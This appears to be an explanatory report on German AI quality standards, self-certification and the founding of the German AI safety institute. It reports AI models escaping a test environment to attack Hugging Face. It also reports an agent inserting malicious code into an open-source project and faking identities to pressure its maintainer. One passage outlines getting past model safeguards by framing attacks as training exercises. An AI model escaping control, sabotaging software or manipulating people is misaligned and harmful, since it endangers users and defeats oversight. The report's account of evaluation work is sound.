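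For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald rebuilt the software and went through the whole cycle. The first version failed on fairness because its datasets contained too little information on age, ethnicity and other characteristics to show whether the software worked equally well for everyone. After they switched to adapted datasets, technical tests exposed further weaknesses, including uneven performance, that an assessment of documents alone could have missed. The improved version was more accurate and met the criteria.

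The result covers only reliability and fairness. Other dimensions had the same medium protection need, but the researchers left them out for lack of time. They also graded a system they had built themselves, but their finding about testing does not depend on lenient grading, because the tests initially made the system look worse and then helped the researchers improve it. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the catalogue is a good way to prepare for the AI Act's requirements but cannot replace harmonised standards.

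The ZERTIFIZIERTE KI partners developed a platform for this kind of testing, along with prototype tools for examining models and data, and tried them with companies from several industries. The project's leader, Fabian Malms, said this had demonstrated trustworthiness on real systems and not just on paper. That claim seems a little strong for prototypes, but the tools do address the catalogue's most obvious weakness, its dependence on what developers write about their own work.

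### MISSION KI and its quality standard

MISSION KI ran from May 2023 to December 2025, led by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, and funded by the federal digital ministry. OECD's *MISSION KI* (2025) reports that, besides the standard, this money paid for a fellowship for researchers who want to found AI companies, software for exchanging data between industries, and innovation and quality centres. One of these centres, in Kaiserslautern, concentrates on health, according to DFKI's *TrustifAI*.

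The original plan was more ambitious than the result. When the government presented the project in Mainz in November 2023, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) promised a *Gütesiegel*, a seal of quality. On 26 November 2025, the partners presented a voluntary standard that companies can apply to themselves. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, helped develop it. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists the other partners as PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS.

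The standard is for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially those of start-ups and smaller companies. OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools that the OECD hosts but does not vet, describes how it works. It divides quality into six dimensions:

- reliability
- security against attacks that target AI in particular
- good, well-protected and well-managed data
- transparency
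- equal treatment of people
- oversight and control by people

The provider first describes the use, then carries out a protection needs analysis, typically rating each need as high, moderate or low. The provider must always assess reliability but can leave out other dimensions, wholly or in part, under conditions the standard defines. For an AI that distributes electricity, for example, non-discrimination matters little, but transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators must be able to check why the power went where it did.

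The grading uses the VCIO method (values, criteria, indicators and observables). A value such as reliability is too abstract to check directly, so the standard divides it into criteria, one of which is performance and robustness. Indicators break each criterion down further, and observables are the concrete things an assessor can look for. The provider grades every observable from A, the best grade, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement.

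These grades combine into one grade for each criterion. The protection need determines the minimum grade, and a high need requires an A. The system passes only if every relevant criterion reaches its minimum. Another passage in the same OECD entry describes comparing grades with the minimum by dimension rather than by criterion, which could let a strong criterion make up for a weak one.

MISSION KI drew its criteria from the Fraunhofer catalogue, the BSI's AIC4 and a VDE specification. VCIO goes back to a 2020 framework by the AI Ethics Impact Group, with grades that resemble the energy labels on fridges. Poretschkin and colleagues had criticised that framework for not analysing the application in enough technical detail. MISSION KI partly addressed this by adding technical tests. Companies can use its open-source software to work through the assessment, store their evidence and access testing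 tools.

A pass applies only to the version that the provider assessed. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions shift substantially, or the provider significantly modifies the system. Outside conditions can shift even though the software stays the same. For instance, customers' questions might change after a new law.

There is little public evidence of how many companies use the standard. The OECD entry contains no use cases, and results from pilots are hard to find. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises help with assessments, which at least shows that the standard outlived the project. It is unclear who has maintained the standard and its software since December 2025.

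### A constructed example: an insurer's assistant

Suppose a small home contents insurer wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions on its website. The company, figures and grades in this example are invented, but the pass rule comes from the standard.

**Use description.** The assistant uses a language model that the insurer rents from a large provider. It searches the policy documents, explains what a policy covers and collects details when a customer reports a loss. It cannot approve or reject a claim, and it passes difficult cases to an employee. The insurer can use the MISSION KI standard because the assistant does not fall into a high-risk category.

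The insurer determines the assistant's protection needs by considering what could go wrong. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers a flooded cellar, the customer may not buy the extra cover and could lose thousands of euros. The insurer therefore rates the need for performance and robustness as high. It also rates the need to protect personal data as high, because a burglary report reveals where somebody lives, what they own and perhaps when they are away.

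The insurer gives itself an A for personal data. It can show that the assistant sees only the logged-in customer's record, that it deletes conversations after a fixed period, and that testers failed to extract other people's data. The insurer gives itself a B for performance and robustness. It asked the assistant 300 questions and found six wrong answers, but employees had written all the questions in complete sentences, and nobody had tried spelling mistakes or questions based on a false assumption.

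| Criterion | Protection need | Minimum grade | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | High | A | A | Passed |
| Performance and robustness | High | A | B | Failed |

The assistant fails overall because its A for data protection cannot offset the B. The insurer can now test it with real customers' questions, correct the errors and assess it again.

It could also change how the assistant is used. If only trained employees consulted the assistant, and checked each answer against the policy before replying to a customer, a wrong answer would do less harm. The protection need might fall to moderate, and a B might be enough for the same model with the same error rate.

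### Does a pass show that an application is trustworthy?

Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, said that the standard makes trustworthy AI verifiable. The OECD entry describes the outcome more cautiously as a plausibility check, in which a pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate to the protection needs. That claim is easier to defend, because a provider can take sensible measures and still have a system that makes serious mistakes.

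One reason for doubt is that the provider may grade its own work. The insurer wants to launch its assistant, so it has an incentive to call a B an A, or to rate a protection need as only moderate. Underrating the need is harder to notice because it lowers the required standard before grading begins. An outside check is optional, and VDE's own service is not quite one, since its consultants guide the customer through the assessment and help document the results.

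The standard's supporters can reply that start-ups have little money and staff for outside audits, and that the law requires little of these systems. The provider also has to record its evidence, so a suspicious customer can ask to see it. These are good reasons to use self-assessment for finding faults, but weaker reasons to rely on it in public procurement, where VDE hopes that authorities will use the criteria to compare products. Authorities should require external validation there, because bidders who grade themselves generously would otherwise have an advantage over honest ones.

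Another objection is that an assessment can grade documents instead of measuring how the system behaves. The Graz trial supports this, because the researchers found some of their system's problems only by testing it. MISSION KI encourages technical tests and supplies tools for them, and the new Fraunhofer tools also support testing. The value of the assessment then depends largely on which tests the provider runs. If the insurer's staff had been less critical of their own 300 questions, the assistant could have received an A without anyone learning how it handles a badly spelt question.

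The standard also does not put a figure on the risk that remains after a pass. Poretschkin and colleagues favour measurable objectives but argue that the right metric and threshold depend on the application. That is a fair reason not to set one figure for everybody, but a provider can still publish its own. The insurer could report its six errors in 300 questions, a rate of 2 percent. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar questions could plausibly be between about 1 and 4 percent, and a customer would still not know whether the typical error concerns opening hours or a flooded cellar. Even so, a buyer would probably learn more from a rough error rate than from a pass alone.

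Models also change after the test. The rule that a result lapses after a significant modification is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the modification. The insurer rents its model, and the provider may update it with little notice. Fraunhofer's catalogue deals with change more directly, since most of its dimensions include a separate risk area for it, with measures for monitoring the application in operation. A small insurer could do something similar by repeating its 300 questions every week and after every known update.

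The harder problem is that assessors may not understand the model well enough to foresee how it will fail. Aleksandra Sowa discussed this in *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), an article in Das Informatik-Magazin, the magazine of Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik. She began with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies have been able to sell AI models whose workings they cannot explain, she pointed out, and even leading scientists may not understand a model years after its release. She concluded that AI needs more robust audits and tests.

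A catalogue-based assessment starts from the intended use, so it works best when that use limits what the system can do. The insurer's assistant can only search some documents and fill in a form, so its failures are fairly easy to foresee. They would be harder to foresee if the insurer let it pay small claims or send emails on its own. Under the MISSION KI standard, the insurer would at least have to start the assessment again, because the assistant's intended purpose would have changed. Maximilian Poretschkin, who heads AI assessment at Fraunhofer IAIS, acknowledged in December 2026 that systems that plan and act independently pose new challenges for assessors, and called the project's results a starting point for solving them.

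## Evaluating frontier models: Germany's new AI safety institute

Evaluating a frontier model means testing what it can do, such as finding flaws in software, and whether its safeguards work when someone tries to misuse it. An audit under the BSI's AIC4 or the draft A5 examines how a provider works, and the Fraunhofer and MISSION KI methods examine one application in its intended use. A frontier evaluation examines the model itself, including uses its developer never wanted. The insurer's assistant could pass every check in the MISSION KI standard without anyone in Germany having tested whether its underlying language model can hack into a bank.

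### How testers evaluate a model

The industry association's position paper, Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, lists capability tests, red teaming, analyses of misuse and studies of security-relevant abilities that emerge in new models. An evaluation of hacking ability might go roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the testers access to the model, ideally before release and in a version with weaker safeguards.
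2. The testers build an imitation of a company network with known flaws and give the model the tools that a human attacker would use.
3. The model makes many attempts, and the testers record how far it gets each time.
4. The testers switch the normal safeguards back on and try to get around them, for instance by presenting the attack as a training exercise.

If the model takes over the network in step 3, it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have done more with better tools or instructions. This is why testers weaken the safeguards and give the model so much freedom.

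That freedom can be dangerous. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, the best-known body of this kind. The British testers had deliberately given AI agents internet access and were not actively monitoring them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute discovered the incident itself and made it public. Wählisch concludes that the German institute will need strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents.

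### From Seoul to Berlin

Germany promised to support such institutes in May 2024, when it endorsed a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the decision to set one up took two more years. Some groups pressed for one in the meantime, including KIRA, a non-profit centre concerned with the risks and effects of AI, whose entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *AI Security Institute* (2025), dates from March 2025.

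The matter became urgent in April 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic held back the general release and let selected organisations use the model to check their own software. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, these were twelve technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The article also cites a Politico survey in which the BSI was the only one of eight European cybersecurity authorities to have had any contact with Anthropic, in the form of conversations. In the news agency dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), BSI president Claudia Plattner said that her agency had learned from the developers how the model worked but had not yet been able to test it.

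German banks discussed the risks of Anthropic's Mythos with the authorities, including the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the financial supervisor BaFin. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that BaFin warned financial firms to prepare to fix newly discovered flaws quickly. A few days later, the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos, according to Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wanted to prevent misuse, but also to keep competition fair. A bank that can use Mythos to search its own systems has an advantage over one that has to wait for access.

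On 8 June the National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to found the institute. The council's stated aim was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

Within a week, Anthropic temporarily shut down Mythos and its more restricted public version, Fable, giving Germans another reason to worry about access. stol.it's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* reports that a US order had barred foreign nationals from both models and that Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

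The government announced the institute's start in Berlin on 31 August. There was no ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). A ministry spokesperson had reportedly said weeks earlier that the core of the institute was already working. Saarland and Bavaria had campaigned to host the institute, and individual members of the Bundestag had argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. Berlin was reportedly chosen because it is close to the ministries the institute will advise, but the choice covers only the first phase.

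### What the institute does now

DE-AISI began as a virtual institution, drawing on existing capacity at the BSI and the BNetzA. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reports that the digital and interior ministries set it up jointly. The BSI is responsible for security and the BNetzA for safety. For example, the BSI might examine whether a model can help a criminal attack a hospital, while the BNetzA might examine whether a model working as an agent could escape its operator's control.

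The two subjects overlap, because an agent that hacks its way out of a test environment is a problem for both agencies. The institute has named cyber risks and loss of control as its main concerns. The BNetzA is a less obvious partner than the BSI, which has published on AI security for years. It is new to AI and took up its central role under the KI-MIG only in the summer of 2026.

The government describes the institute as a "think and do tank", not a regulator. It already exchanges information with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office, the European Commission's department for general-purpose AI.

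In a second phase, the institute is to cover more subjects and have more capacity. Pralle and colleagues note that it is also meant to assess the opportunities of advanced AI and to share security findings with companies and civil society. The government told parliament that there were no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's 27 October summary, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

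Little is known about the first phase either. The government does not seem to have published staff numbers or a budget, and by early December no model evaluation seems to have appeared under the institute's name. It is also unclear which unreleased models, if any, the institute can test. The UK institute, founded in 2023, recruited a team of leading researchers within eleven weeks, according to Bitkom, and now employs more than 250 people. But it was a new organisation with strong backing from the prime minister, whereas the German institute started inside two existing agencies.

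### The case for a separate institute

The argument for a separate institute has three premises: the state needs its own knowledge of frontier models, existing bodies cannot supply it, and developers will share more with a body that does not regulate them.

The need for knowledge is the easiest to defend. Bitkom says the government lacks a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, a May 2026 letter in the Bundestag's lobby register, complained that the German and European security debate paid too little attention to AI as a cyberweapon. It cited tests by the UK institute as evidence of what Mythos could do. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, but Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by the effect on the EU market, not by the danger to a single member state. A model that was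 good at breaking into software used mainly by German waterworks might matter much more to the German government than to the AI Office.

The shutdown in June offers only limited support for this premise, because a German institute would probably have lost access to Mythos along with everybody else. It could still have tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the most capable models are not among them.

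The claim that existing bodies cannot do the work is weaker. The BSI had led the government's work on AI security until then, according to dpa's report on Newswav, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. It could not test Mythos in April because Anthropic had not given it access, and a new institute might well have been refused too. Anthropic was at least talking to the BSI. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get access, so an existing agency can obtain it.

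The existing bodies probably cannot hire enough experts in frontier AI. The BSI's Saarbrücken branch, where two of its AI units work, had about 30 staff in 2025. Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary public-sector pay is enough to attract such experts, and they cite an industry report in which pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment had risen by 45 percent since 2023. This is a good argument for better pay and more posts, but it supports a separate institute only if the government could not make an exception to ordinary pay inside the BSI.

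Opponents of a new body can also point to duplication. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the security research centre CISPA and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg drew up a detailed concept for an institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against just building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wants an umbrella organisation for existing work, with links to standards bodies, developers, industry, researchers and authorities. Bitkom also wants to avoid duplicating the work of the BSI and the BNetzA. In the first phase, the two agencies do the work themselves, which largely avoids duplication but makes the institute's independence from regulators harder to establish.

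### Will developers trust an institute run by two regulators?

Developers share unreleased models with such institutes voluntarily. According to Pralle and colleagues, the current arrangement could put them off, because a developer might fear that telling DE-AISI about a weakness in its model will lead to an investigation. The BNetzA cannot enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models itself, but it can ask the European Commission to use its powers where this is necessary for the BNetzA's own market surveillance. The BSI also has enforcement powers in information security.

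The BSI replies that DE-AISI is not designed to regulate or to carry out market surveillance. Pralle and colleagues find this promising. The reply explains what the institute will do, but not what the two agencies may do with information that their staff obtain while working for it. They suggest that DE-AISI could give the agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer. That would be workable if the institute were a separate organisation. In the first phase, however, the agencies are the institute, so the arrangement would require strict internal limits on sharing information, and developers would have to trust those limits.

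A clear separation might not bring access either. The UK institute does not regulate, and it has tested important models before their release. Bitkom attributes this to the quality of its research, which benefits the developers. But Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that even the UK institute has had difficulty getting access before release. In August 2026 OpenAI registered to lobby for the creation of a German institute (OpenAI, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts*, 2026). This suggests that the company would cooperate, though a developer has obvious reasons to prefer a tester that cannot punish it.

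Wählisch has the opposite worry, that an institute without powers will depend too much on the companies. If it criticises a developer too strongly, it may not get access to the next model. A developer can also say in its own reports that a government institute tested a model, without disclosing what the testers found or whether they considered the developer's response adequate. Nobody has yet specified which authority can demand a correction if DE-AISI finds a serious danger, or when the public should be told.

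Wählisch's proposal for a formal process for acting on findings conflicts with the separation that Pralle and colleagues want. Developers will treat the institute as part of the regulator if it sends every serious finding to the BSI or the AI Office. But if it passes on none, it may know that a model can disable a power grid and be unable to do much about it. The best compromise is probably a short list of findings that the institute must pass on, such as evidence of an imminent attack, published in advance so that developers know the terms before they share a model.

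The government has meanwhile moved towards compulsory tests. *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Germany joined other states in backing an international initiative for binding safety tests and independent checks of very capable models. In October the BSI's president called the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*, 2026). Given these positions, the institute, which draws on the BSI's staff, may not rely on voluntary cooperation indefinitely.

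### What the institute should test

Bitkom wants the institute to have a narrow mandate. It would study whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, help build weapons of mass destruction, escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale. It would leave employment law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to others. KIRA's entry also describes an independent scientific institute that would focus on AI-related threats to national security and explicitly would not be a regulator.

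The Institute for Law & AI mostly agrees but would define the scope by dangers rather than by type of model. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised systems such as genome language models, which work with genetic sequences and might help someone design a pathogen. They also warn that too wide a definition of frontier AI could overstretch the safety institute.

As Wählisch describes their proposal, the DFKI researchers want a much broader mandate, covering privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. These issues are serious, and people in Germany encounter them more often than cyberweapons. But the BNetzA and other authorities already deal with many of them under the AI Act. An institute that has not yet published an evaluation would do better to start with the few tests that no other German body carries out.

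Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the global technology firms, so its preference for an institute without regulatory powers is also convenient for its members. KIRA does not have the same commercial interest but reached a similar view.

The TÜV companies put more weight on independent testing than on research. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a 2026 white paper written with TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier models, the development of testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. In November, the trade magazine manage it covered the demands in *Frontier-KI*, under a headline that contrasted independent tests with trust in manufacturers. Under Bitkom's plan, the state would learn more about a model, but a developer could still refuse access or ignore the results, which a binding framework could prevent.

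The TÜV companies presumably hope to carry out some of these tests, so they have an interest here as well. Like DE-AISI, they would need early access, secure computing facilities and people who know how to bring out a model's full capabilities. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. An inspector can measure a car's braking force against a fixed limit, but the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so a limit on it would have to take account of who gets the model and how well its safeguards work.

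### Legal form, pay and money

Bitkom and the Institute for Law & AI both favour a GmbH (a limited liability company) owned entirely by the federal government. Bitkom presents this as the way to set up the institute quickly, while Pralle and colleagues call it a promising option. The main reason is pay, since a rule known as the *Besserstellungsverbot* normally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

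Changing the legal form does not remove that rule. Pralle and colleagues take SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, as their model. SPRIND is a GmbH with its own law, which lets it pay more where there are compelling reasons. The law also lets it manage 30 percent of its annual federal allocation more freely and carry that money over into later years. DE-AISI would need a similar law. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get comparable freedom.

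A GmbH would not necessarily be independent of politics. As sole owner, the government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. This would keep the institute accountable, but it would also allow a new government to change the institute's purpose. Wählisch gives the example of the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and focused its mission more on national security, innovation and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. The legislature could write both into the law required for the pay exemption.

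The funding proposals range from 60 million euros to at least 75 million euros a year. The UK institute receives 66 million pounds, which Bitkom converts to more than 76 million euros, and has priority access to government computing power. Bitkom asks for at least 100 million euros in total for the first two years and at least 75 million a year after that. It proposes releasing the money in stages, and only as the institute hires top people.

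That condition would protect taxpayers from paying for an expensive institute that lacks the necessary expertise. It could also make hiring harder, because a leading researcher may want to see a secure budget before giving up a better-paid job. Bitkom's answer is to first recruit a technical director with an international reputation, who would then build the team. The government could at least guarantee the director's budget before starting the search.
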